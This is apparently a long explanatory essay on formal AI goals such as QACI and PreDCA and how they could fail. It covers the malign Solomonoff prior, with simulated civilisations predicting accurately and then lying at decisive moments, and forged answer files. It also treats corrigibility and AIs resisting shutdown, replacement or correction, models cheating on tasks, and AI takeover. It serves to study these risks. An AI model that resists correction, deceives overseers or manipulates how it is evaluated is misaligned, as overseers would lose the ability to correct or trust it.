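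But Minecraft was easier in other ways. In training, the computer had the blueprint and could score every block exactly, but nobody can score an AI's guesses about what a person would conclude after centuries of reflection. Mistakes were also easy to fix, because a participant could break a misplaced block.

Good average performance is also less reassuring for a powerful maximiser than for a helper, which mostly meets situations that its user creates. A maximiser's search tends to pick out plans that it has overvalued, so the AI could end up choosing the rare cases that random testing is likely to miss.

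## Whether the formula picks out the right person in the right world

AssistanceZero had to infer what its partner wanted, but the game specified who the partner was and which world they were in. A formal goal starts with neither specified, and it can't use a name such as "Ana" or "Earth". The formula has to describe its person in mathematics alone, and the description must fit that person better than it fits anyone or anything else in all the possible worlds the formula covers.

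### Values that depend on a person's picture of the world

Finding Ana is not enough if the things she values match nothing in the AI's model of the world. People mostly value things they infer and never sense directly, which Wentworth calls latent variables in *The Pointers Problem*. Trees are an example, since the eye receives only light and the brain infers the tree. People also care about things they will never find out, such as whether a person who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life.

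An AI that learns from people's judgements can confuse what they judge to be good with what they want. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows somebody pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is under way in some of them, but the person ranks a world lower only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't help much, because nobody can foresee everything an action will cause. The person may also lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a medieval farmer would have with genetic engineering.

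The AI should therefore serve the things themselves rather than the person's estimate of them, but some of those things may not exist. Wentworth imagines someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If the AI adopts this person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, and if it uses a better model, that model will contain no ghosts to make happy. Trees are an easier case because studying one tree teaches you something about the others, so even an alien would have reason to form the concept. The pointers problem is to state which things in the world, if any, correspond to the parts of a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

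QACI postpones this problem by leaving concepts such as happiness to the person in the imagined weeks. PreDCA has to extract values from a person, so it needs a solution from the start. Kosoy expresses every utility function in terms of which computations the universe is running, which gives the AI and the person a shared vocabulary. This suits values about minds, if minds are computations, but it is less obvious how it would suit someone who values an ancient forest.

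### How an impostor could outweigh the real world

The formula also has to give enough weight to the real world. Christiano argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", because much of its weight could go to programs that contain scheming agents. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in more detail.

The prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, however long it takes to run. Suppose someone uses it to predict what Maya will type next. One suitable program simulates Maya and her room, but it has to contain a full description of both. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out her keyboard. It would take far longer to run but could be shorter, because the early universe may have been much simpler than Maya's brain. A third simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and outputs whatever they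 predict.

A program of this last kind could be short. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, and it can produce very complicated behaviour. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. To the shortest version, Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading one cell at regular intervals, for a total of about 16. Xu treats 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

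Intelligent beings in such a universe could study its physics and realise that short programs contain them. They could then work out which cells those programs read and take control of them. If someone in another universe relies on the prior for an important decision, the beings can influence it by changing the prediction. Their best plan is to predict accurately for a long time, so that their program stays in contention, and then give a false answer when it matters. The program needs no extra code to produce the false answer, because the beings come up with the plan themselves.

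Whether the simulators succeed depends on how long the honest program is. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains why she thinks the honest program is at a severe disadvantage. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, but an AI receives pixels from a camera. To predict the pixels, a program needs both the laws and bridge rules, which translate the fields into what this particular camera records. The laws may be elegant, but the bridge rules are long and messy. Simulators can avoid most of this extra length by simulating exactly what the AI sees and writing the result where a short program is likely to read it.

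Some invented lengths show how this could work:

| Part of the program | Real universe | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 450 bits |
| Directions to the AI's data | 300 bits | 240 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 690 bits |

The impostor is 10 bits shorter, so the ratio of the weights is

2⁻⁶⁹⁰ ÷ 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If these two programs are the only ones that fit everything the AI has seen so far, the impostor gets about 99.9 per cent of the probability. Suppose a formal goal averages scores over the two, weighted by probability. The real universe gives a safe action a score of 1 and a harmful one a score of 0, and the impostor's agents have arranged the reverse. The safe action then averages about 0.001 and the harmful one about 0.999.

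Other considerations could increase the impostors' weight. Xu guesses that they might care only about the one universe in a million where people use a version of the prior that happens to favour them. They could then put a million times as much weight on those universes, a gain of about 20 bits. Concentrating on the one decision in 1,000 that matters most would add another 10 bits. Wei Dai suggested that an advanced civilisation could run a trillion simulations. If each were about as easy to describe as the original world, together they would have a trillion times its weight, a gain of about 40 bits.

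### Whether the impostors would succeed

Nobody has measured any of these lengths. Wyeth was sceptical at first but came to take the argument more seriously, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025). He was persuaded because the Solomonoff prior has no built-in assumption that its user is a thinking machine. A hypothesis that starts from physics has to specify that the data come from a robot and not from the inside of a star. Simulators would only be interested in decision makers, so their hypothesis needs almost no extra length to specify this.

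Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because an attack would have to meet so many conditions. The attackers' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference.

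Rival civilisations might want different things and cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that weights fall so steeply with length that the simplest civilisation could dominate. Even 100 equally simple ones could take turns, each interfering with 1 per cent probability.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more basic objection in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The attackers live in a computable universe and the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so they can't simulate anyone who really uses it. People who need answers would use an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that has to evolve a civilisation before it predicts anything is extremely slow. One reader replied that the attackers don't have to reproduce the whole calculation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess which advice the officials will trust without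 building a copy of the government. For nostalgebraist, the analogy leaves open the central question of whether anyone can understand such a search well enough to steer it without being able to carry it out.

QACI has some protection of this kind, because a moment's weight falls with the square of the number of computing steps before it. If the impostor's universe takes a billion times as many steps to reach the relevant moment, that moment's weight falls by a factor of 10¹⁸, or about 60 bits. That would easily defeat the impostor in the table. But Xu estimates that specifying an important decision made using a particular version of the prior takes at least a megabyte, or eight million bits. Impostors who could save even 0.001% of that would gain 80 bits.

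In a review of Xu's post, Wentworth objects that, given enough data, the Solomonoff prior predicts as well as any program can in any computable world. Agents that use their influence to make false predictions lose it when the true data arrive. He thinks trouble arises only where this guarantee fails, for example when a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. Researchers have to solve that problem anyway, and he expects the malign agents to disappear once they do.

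Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that the agents can wait for a decision on which nobody will ever get feedback, but agreed that the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. A formal goal is an unusually bad case, because nobody will ever observe what Ana would have written in reply to a question she never received, whereas a false weather forecast is exposed the next day. Wentworth's guarantee therefore gives QACI little protection at the step where QACI needs it most. Xu makes a similar point about using the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function for the entire future, which would be as attractive to the attackers as any decision could be.

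A different prior might not remove the danger. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, contends that the argument depends little on the details of the Solomonoff prior. Kosoy thinks the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. Such an AI could conclude that it is probably living in one of the attackers' simulations without simulating them itself, by reasoning about which civilisations are likely to exist and what they would want.

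### False copies of the QACI file

QACI can also find the wrong file within the right universe. Leake distinguishes "naive" mislocations, which happen by chance, from "adversarial" ones, which somebody arranges. In a naive mislocation, for example, a program might read the right pattern out of random noise and treat the noise as a person's answer.

Chance errors should mostly average out. Suppose the correct location has 20 per cent of the weight and gives scores of 0.9 for action A and 0.1 for action B. It adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to A's lead over B. If the other 80 per cent is spread evenly over 10,000 wrong locations with random scores, they will typically shift that lead by only about 0.003. But a search through a vast number of actions will find some whose scores are raised much more by chance, so the correct location still needs a decent share of the weight.

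Leake also found that errors would accumulate if the formula had to locate the question file again for every question in a chain. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, only about 37 per cent of chains would get through 100 questions without an error. Her solution is to locate the file once and pass that location to later questions.

Errors caused by an adversary are much harder to deal with. The formula looks for answers in a future that may contain AIs with their own goals. Such an AI could create many files that look like answers, each containing a scoring function that serves its goal. If the formula counted all matching files equally, a trillion forgeries would outweigh the one file that Ana saved.

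Leake suggests computing the signature from the answer together with information closely tied to our world, but an AI that can do the same computation can sign its forgeries. Keeping only the earliest match is a stronger defence, because it relies on the order of events rather than the forger's lack of skill. But some ways of reading the world won't find Ana's file, and the earliest match for those could be a forgery. Leake only hopes that genuine answers will outweigh the others.

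The two supporting files make it harder for another world to be mistaken for ours. Leake considered letting the search programs share information with these files, to make it easier to describe where to look. She rejected the idea because a program could then simply contain the files without finding them in any world. She also considered replacing the files with a link to the whole internet, which the AI would read as needed. That might be much harder to forge, but she thought the security risks probably ruled it out.

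Even a file of several gigabytes might not be unique if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is correct. On that interpretation, every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so an alien AI that generated files from quantum noise would produce every possible file somewhere, including copies of the question and the supporting files. Each branch would have a tiny share of the weight, but Leake doesn't know whether that is enough protection, and she asks for help from someone who understands the physics better.

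In her remaining defences, Leake accepts that some hostile scoring functions will get through. She has in mind a bargaining rule called Rose, which is supposed to resist threats. She also suggests giving extreme scores less weight, or giving each scoring function a limited number of votes to distribute. These measures would limit what a small hostile minority could gain, but would do little against the hostile majority expected under the malign prior argument. Leake hopes the people in the imagined weeks will devise a decision theory that makes the threat harmless, but that helps only if their answers count.

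Taking the earliest answer doesn't stop simulators either. They control the whole history of their simulated Earth, so they can change what Ana writes on the Monday she opens the file. The signature would be valid, the supporting files would match and no earlier answer would exist. Many of QACI's failures look fixable, but this one comes from how it weights worlds, so better rules for finding files won't remove it.

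### How PreDCA looks for its user

PreDCA addresses the problem of simulators more directly. Its hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, without bridge rules. The AI knows its own source code, so it searches each hypothetical universe for a place where that code is running. The inputs the code receives there are what the AI should be observing if the hypothesis is true.

In the invented example, this removes the second row of the table. The real universe is then 50 bits shorter than the impostor, so its weight is about a thousand trillion times as large. Kosoy claims only that malign hypotheses lose their astronomical advantage, not that they are eliminated. An AI could then use a safeguard such as taking an action only if it is acceptable under every hypothesis with more than a billionth of the probability. Christiano apparently replied that the safeguard works only if the real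 universe is within about 30 bits of the leading impostor, since 30 bits is a factor of a billion. He doubted that removing bridge rules was enough to ensure this, because impostors would still gain from concentrating on the decisions they care about.

PreDCA then looks for agents among the running programs. Kosoy's theory includes a method for deciding which utility function a program serves. The method rates the program as more capable the fewer alternative ways of behaving would serve that function better. For example, a program that plays chess better than almost any other possible program counts as a very capable agent with the goal of winning at chess.

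Next, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented its existence by acting differently. The person who pressed the start button is one. Their cat may be another, because it could have chewed through the power cable. Distant aliens may also qualify, because they could have invaded Earth long ago. Anybody simulating the AI's world would be a precursor too, because they could have chosen not to run the simulation.

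Kosoy originally planned to discard every hypothesis with a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. That should remove most malign simulations. The AI would identify the humans among the remaining precursors, perhaps using a rough model of the brain, and pursue a combination of their utility functions. To serve only its user, the AI would choose the agent with the quickest two-way connection to it, since the user sees its output almost immediately and other people learn of it later, if at all. The AI would consider people only as they were before it changed them, so it would gain nothing by altering their values.

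Kosoy herself noticed a flaw in the definition of a precursor. If a hypothesis makes it certain that Ana will create the AI, we can't ask what would happen if she didn't without contradicting the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also checking vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Ana's choice open. The flaw seems to be a detail that can be repaired.

### Soto's critique and Kosoy's answers

Soto raised a deeper problem with finding the running programs. Kosoy's method detects any computation the universe has information about, even one it doesn't run. Suppose one program looks for a contradiction in a set of axioms and another looks for a proof that there is none. If either succeeds, the other must fail, so a universe that runs only one of them also has information about the other.

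Soto pressed the point with another example. A program simulates a room in which a computer searches for the contradiction and, if it finds it, gives a person an electric shock. The program outputs whether the person screamed. Anyone could work out that output from the search alone, so he asked whether the search would count as containing a person. Kosoy replied that it wouldn't, because a room with a person in it involves many other computations, including everything the person does while waiting, and the search gives no information about them. This is a good answer for people, whose behaviour is rich in detail, but the method's original quirk remains.

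Soto also objected that the theory can assign only positive value to running a computation, so an AI built on it would always want more computations to run. The theory can't represent a preference for less suffering, so PreDCA can't serve ordinary human values until this restriction is removed. Soto expected that to take a theoretical breakthrough. This is a serious problem for Kosoy's framework, but not for formal goals in general.

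His main worry was that attackers could get past the filter by making their simulations resemble a human user in whatever ways it checks. PreDCA has to search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and a filter built on a model of human thought would have to be extremely precise.

Kosoy answered that she no longer thought the brain model or most of the filtering was necessary. She conjectures that two agents who share a universe and can each see what the other sees will reach compatible beliefs if they start from similar assumptions. If the AI had good reason to think it was in a simulation, so would its user, and the AI would still recognise the user and act on their behalf.

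Soto then asked whether simulators could make tiny changes that gave them a faster connection to the AI than the user had. Kosoy replied that a convincing simulation has to reproduce everything the AI sees, including the user's responses, so simulators can't slow the real exchange much. PreDCA would accept any agent whose connection was fast enough, and would discard hypotheses with no such agent or more than one. Kosoy was more concerned about simulations that represent the user so crudely that the user no longer counts as an agent.

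Kosoy answered the complaint that there are too many possible attacks to block by comparing the problem to cryptography. Some cryptographic protocols are secure against every attack, given their assumptions, even though nobody could list all the attacks. The comparison shows that a general defence is possible in principle. But the agreement result is still a conjecture, and it may require the AI and the user to have similar utility functions already. If so, the result would assume much of what PreDCA is supposed to achieve.

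### Influence on the person who defines the goal

Even if the formula picks out the right person in the right world, the AI could still influence that person. A commenter raised this worry about Christiano's 2012 proposal, in which imaginary people output the number that the AI tries to increase, and came to see it as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

One reply was that the people should choose their standard before they look at the AI. Suppose they first write a rule that gives 1 if the AI cures diseases without harming anyone and 0 otherwise, and then let a program apply it. The AI's actions still determine the number, as they should, but can't affect the rule.

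QACI and PreDCA build in a similar precaution by taking their values from a time before the AI could act. This protects against that AI without depending on outwitting it. The protection is weaker against other agents, because a careless calculation during Ana's weeks could contain another, hostile AI that writes to her. The care that Leake asks of her is reasonable to expect for one week but harder to guarantee over thousands.

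The simulators are harder to deal with, because any formula that searches all possible worlds gives agents in those worlds a reason to imitate whatever it searches for. Builders could avoid the search by letting the AI identify its user from its ordinary knowledge of people and places, as existing assistants do. But the goal would then depend on the AI's own concepts, and Orthogonal chose a mathematical goal to avoid that dependence.

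## Whether a mistake in the goal could be corrected

A formula that picked out an impostor would do limited harm if the AI's builders could notice the mistake and replace the formula. But an AI that maximises the faulty formula has a reason to stop them. Suppose it expects a score of 100 if it carries on and 20 if the builders replace the formula, because the corrected AI would work towards something else. The new formula might rank these two futures the other way round, but the AI judges them by its current formula, so it will give up anything less than 80 points to prevent the replacement.

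The AI has the same reason to resist shutdown, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares such an AI to an employee who uses legal technicalities and manipulation to avoid being fired.

In 2015 Soares and three colleagues set five conditions for a corrigible AI. It should shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the off switch, not try to get the switch pressed, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise do its job. These conditions are hard to combine because an AI will resist shutdown if it loses points by shutting down and seek shutdown if it gains them.

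Orthogonal's first AI would halt after one answer, so it couldn't resist correction. But Leake expects it to launch a second AI, which would protect its goal from changes, so the formula would have to be right the first time.

### Karnofsky's objection and Yudkowsky's change of view

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published an assessment of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AI's utility function was safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on.

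The programmers might express their values wrongly, or express them correctly and find that the values led to terrible outcomes. Even if the goal were sound, the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed a great deal. Karnofsky's main reason for concern was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and respond to the results.

His figure could hold even if no single step is hopeless. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If testing caught nine in ten mistakes, each step would be right 98 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 82 per cent of the time.

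Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, agreed that a proof guarantees little by itself, because most plausible goals that someone could prove stable would kill everyone. Safety depends mostly on proving the right thing. But he thought Karnofsky was far too confident that experts would fail to find the right thing to prove. He argued that human wishes are complicated but the number of pitfalls is limited, because the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. Coherent extrapolated volition also included some provision for detecting errors.

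Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, argued in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that not trying would be worse, because somebody would then almost certainly build an unsafe AI. He concluded that the objection counted against trying only if Karnofsky had a safer alternative.

Karnofsky proposed a program that would work out a plan and print it, but have no means of carrying it out. People would question the program about the plan's effects, adjust it until its plans looked safe, and carry out the plans themselves. Yudkowsky replied that people often couldn't check such a plan. For example, a chess computer's full reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions. A printed answer can also do harm. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program prints that they will certainly die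 of it soon. The person then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky showed that inspecting a very capable system's plans is not enough to make it safe, but this doesn't make an untested formula any safer. Developers have since worked much more as Karnofsky recommended, by building systems, watching them fail and adjusting them, which works only if the failures are survivable.

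By 2022 Yudkowsky had moved much closer to Karnofsky's estimate. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which wants exactly what people would want after extrapolation and so never needs to be stopped, from a corrigible AI, which has imperfect values but lets people correct it. Yudkowsky thought a sovereign was out of reach because human values are too complicated to teach correctly on the first try. A corrigible AI seemed less hopeless to him but still unworkable. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without seeking it.

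Yudkowsky didn't call either task impossible for researchers with a century and unlimited retries. In 2012 he had said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had 200 years and wrong guesses carried no penalty. His later pessimism is therefore mostly about having one attempt and too little time. That pessimism applies directly to QACI, because Leake regards QACI as an implementation of the goal that Yudkowsky now thinks nobody can get right on the first try.

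### Letting a person decide

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an AI that would have its own reason to accept shutdown. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and being switched off is worth 0.

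Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, who knows which it is. Then

Acting at once = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

Waiting = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot gains 5 points by leaving the off switch alone, because the person will use it only when the action is bad. But the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can turn into a loss if the person sometimes makes mistakes.

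| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for someone who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

In this example, the gain from waiting is

10 × (chance that the action is bad − chance that the person judges wrongly)

The robot therefore defers only while it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no doubt has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person.

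Sometimes this is sensible. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. The danger is that a very capable AI may come to treat everyone in much the same way, even on questions where they are right and it is wrong.

### What the AI cannot learn from people

An AI usually becomes more certain as it learns. Once it has learned everything people can teach it about its goal, it has no further reason to let them decide. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It has a reason to study people because it isn't sure what the colour is, but nothing they tell it about colours will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

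Defenders of the approach reply that an AI that has learned people's values correctly no longer needs correction. That is true, but even if the AI starts out uncertain about those values, its builders still have to specify the goal well enough that the correct values are among the possibilities the AI considers and that it will learn them from the evidence.

The problem is worse for QACI. People could correct its AI's guesses about the formula's answer, but not the formula itself. The AI would be unsure what that answer is, so if the formula really refers to Ana, people's protests are good evidence about what she would have said. If the formula refers to an impostor, the same protests are weak evidence about the impostor's answer, and the AI has no reason to heed them.

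Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a simple programming error can have the same effect. In his game, a safe action is worth 1 point and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. Only the person knows what the risky action is worth. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the AI's code has a sign error, which makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty AI prefers the risky action whatever the person says. In 5 per cent of games the AI has the error and the true value is −50, which lowers people's average score by 2.5 points per game. They can never earn more than 2 points in a game, so their average score is negative however well they play.

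An off switch changes nothing if the AI decides whether to obey it. Carey then hard-coded the AI to shut down on command. People could ask for the safe action first and order a shutdown if the AI ignored them. This strategy earned an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points. But the large losses returned if the faulty AI could find a way to avoid the switch.

The obvious repairs also fail. If the AI gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If it instead gets exactly the points it would have earned by continuing, it accepts shutdown when avoiding it would lower its score even slightly, but avoids shutdown when doing so would raise its score slightly, perhaps because it can use the off switch's parts for something else.

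Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved that an AI which learns people's values will accept shutdown under certain conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows everything the person has observed. Few real operators could guarantee these conditions. Carey had already argued in 2017 that shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified module, because people need an off switch most when the rest of the system has gone wrong.

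### Nayebi's formal design

Some researchers have tried to build obedience into the agent's mathematics. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that removes a maximiser's incentive to resist changes to its goal, and proved that the layer works in a large set of environments without strong hostile forces.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, went further by giving the agent five separate scores in a strict order of priority:

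1. Waiting for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. Doing the task.

The weights have to be far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh the penalty for disobedience. Suppose the first score has a weight of 10, the last has a weight of 1, and each runs from −1 to 1. The agent gets 10 points for waiting and loses 10 for acting without approval. The task can change its total by at most 2 points, so the agent waits even if it is certain that its plan is good. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot was no longer willing to wait once it had no doubt.

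For a single decision, Nayebi proved that the best policy for such an agent is to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and only then do the task as well as it can. If developers train the scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that grows in proportion to the errors. Any new agent the original agent launches must inherit the same five scores.

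Nayebi also proved that a corrigible agent is not necessarily beneficial, since an obedient agent can do harm if nobody stops it. His guarantee of benefit for a single decision therefore assumes that an overseer always switches the agent off when its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

The guarantee for a long series of decisions is much weaker than it first appears. It uses a discount factor, γ, which says how much the agent cares about the next round compared with the present one. The theorem requires the safety margin for each priority to exceed

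2 × (sum of the weights) × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't be larger than that score's own weight, w. The three priorities above it have larger weights, so the sum is more than 4w. The condition therefore requires w > 8w × γ ÷ (1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent would care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one, and less than an eighty-first as much about the round after that, so nobody could use it for a project lasting months. An agent with a higher γ and the same priorities might still behave well, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

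The theorem's guarantee of benefit over many rounds is even weaker, because it holds only if the worst safe round is as valuable as the best possible one. Nayebi also warns that existing measures of honesty and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), but that tasks lasting several hours will need much richer training data.

Builders could fit a formal goal into this design by putting the QACI formula in fifth place, below obedience, so that people could veto its mistakes. But people would have to recognise those mistakes, and few could read a command that launches a new AI and tell whether that AI was safe. The four safety scores also have to refer to a real switch, real people and true statements. Nayebi suggests learned stand-ins for the scores, such as the probability a language model assigns to stopping, but these would again depend on trained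 concepts, which Leake wanted to avoid.

### Raising capability gradually

People can correct mistakes much more easily in a weak system than in a strong one, which was the main concern of the reader who wanted a "capabilities dial" on Leake's plan. The reader pictured a good AI as friendly and only slightly more intelligent than humans. It could either solve several deep theoretical problems and build a successor, or use its existing abilities in fields such as biotechnology and computer security to end the immediate danger. Using existing abilities seemed far easier to the reader, but QACI's boxed AI would have to solve the theoretical problems and build a successor. The reader admitted that every plan they had seen for building the slightly superhuman AI also looked doomed.

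Orthogonal responded to a similar request by saying it hoped that scoring actions would let weaker systems return readable advice, and that a stronger system might explain how to build a corrigible AI.

This could make early tests less dangerous, but the tests might not reveal an error in the formula. Suppose the formula assigns 0.6 to a page of good advice and, by mistake, 0.9 to a command that launches a hostile AI. A weak solver can't find the command, so it returns the advice every time and its builders grow confident. When they make the solver strong enough to find the command, it returns that instead. Gradual testing helps most when a weak system makes smaller versions of the mistakes a strong one would make, and a formula for everything doesn't guarantee that.

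Another reader asked whether the AI could satisfice, that is, accept any action that was good enough instead of looking for the best. The reader worried that the formula's highest-scoring way to save the world might be one that nobody had foreseen or would like.

Choosing at random among high-scoring actions, rather than maximising, could greatly reduce the risk from a mistake in the formula. Suppose 10,000 good actions score between 0.8 and 0.9, and the formula mistakenly gives 0.99 to ten disastrous ones. A maximiser would choose one of the disastrous actions. An AI that chose at random among all the actions scoring at least 0.8 would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so.

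But a real search tends to find some actions more easily than others, rather than drawing at random. If the easiest good-enough action to find is a command that launches a powerful maximiser, a satisficer may well choose it. An AI that tries to be as sure as possible of passing the threshold is also maximising its chance of success, and more resources would usually raise that chance. Satisficing therefore reduces the harm from some errors in the formula, but only if the builders also control how the AI searches and what its action can set in motion.

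### Whether safe AI needs a goal worth maximising

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether an AI's goal needs to be perfect. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that AIs built with current methods will have alien motives that lead to catastrophe. He accepts that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values would leave a world of almost no value to people. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that this leaves much more room for error.

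His proposal depends on the difference between caring about outcomes and caring about one's own actions. An AI that tried to minimise its lies would tell one today to avoid telling five later, while an AI with a rule against lying would refuse, even if it expected to tell five later as a result. Similarly, an AI that wanted to obey as many instructions as possible would resist an instruction to shut down so that it could obey a thousand more, but one that only considers whether its present action follows its instructions would shut down.

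Carlsmith thinks research on corrigibility has focused too much on agents that maximise a single fixed utility function. This may partly explain why MIRI has struggled to find a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown. He also points out that even an AI with perfect long-term values would probably take over the world, because it could do more good in control. He wants to avoid any takeover, so he would reject even a successful sovereign.

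An AI could behave safely even if its motives were strange. An image classifier can be reliable enough for ordinary use even though it makes mistakes that no human would. Carlsmith argues that an AI's aversion to seizing power similarly has to work only in the situations the AI actually meets, and developers can limit how many of those give it a chance to seize power.

He concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years, and that this will put pressure on any rules those AIs follow. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take control without technically lying, and a list of prohibitions helps less when the AI has more routes to control. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down power. If developers have to do this at first, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

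The cheating that AISI and Gray Swan measured supports his worry, since current models sometimes break explicit rules to finish a task. The cheating also supports his case for correctable systems, because developers found it and could train against it, which they would have no opportunity to do with a maximiser that had a faulty formula.

Leake would answer that correctable systems are too weak to end the danger from other AIs. She believes an AI can do that only after it has left human control and improved itself enormously. If so, people will eventually need a goal that remains safe under extreme optimisation, and Carlsmith's approach only postpones the problem. Carlsmith expects the delay to be valuable, because AIs of intermediate ability could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe.

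## Whether machine-checked proofs make narrower specifications workable

The correctable AIs that Carlsmith wants would still need something to catch their mistakes before those mistakes did damage. Some researchers think mathematical proofs could do this if they didn't also have to cover everything people value. These researchers specify only what an AI must not do in one bounded task, and ask for a proof that it won't.

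*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a design with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which results are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in every situation the model allows, or that the chance of a violation stays below some limit. The model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and overestimate any whose size is uncertain.

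### A refrigerator with a proof

Suppose a clinic lets an AI decide when to run the cooler in its vaccine refrigerator, to save electricity. The specification requires the temperature to stay between 2 and 8 °C. In the engineers' world model, the temperature rises by at most 0.4 degrees a minute with the cooler off and never falls. With the cooler on, it falls by at most 0.5 degrees a minute and never rises. The thermometer is wrong by at most 0.5 degrees.

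The engineers add a short program that can overrule the AI once a minute. It turns the cooler on if the thermometer reads 6 or more and off if it reads 4 or less. Between those readings the AI does as it likes. The proof has two cases:

If the cooler is off, the reading is below 6, so the true temperature is below 6.5, and a minute later it is below 6.5 + 0.4 = 6.9.

If the cooler is on, the reading is above 4, so the true temperature is above 3.5, and a minute later it is above 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0.

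The temperature can't fall in the first case or rise in the second. So if it is between 2 and 8 now, it will still be in that range a minute from now, and the same argument applies to every minute after that.

The proof doesn't depend on how the AI makes its choices. It would still hold if the AI were a huge neural network that nobody understands, or even if the AI were trying to spoil the vaccines. For this one task, the engineers have avoided Soares's problem of getting a trained system to pursue a chosen goal.

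But the proof guarantees a safe temperature only if the model is accurate. If the power fails, or a nurse leaves the door open and the temperature jumps from 6.4 to 8.4 in a minute, the vaccines get too warm even though the proof is still valid. The specification also doesn't cover vaccines that were already spoiled on delivery, or a cooler that wears out because the AI switches it every minute.

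A limit on probability can allow for some of this. If the chance that the model fails on any given day is at most 1 in 10,000, the chance of a failure within a year is at most 365 ÷ 10,000, or 3.65 per cent. Somebody still has to estimate the 1 in 10,000 from experience with refrigerators and nurses.

### Dickson's objections

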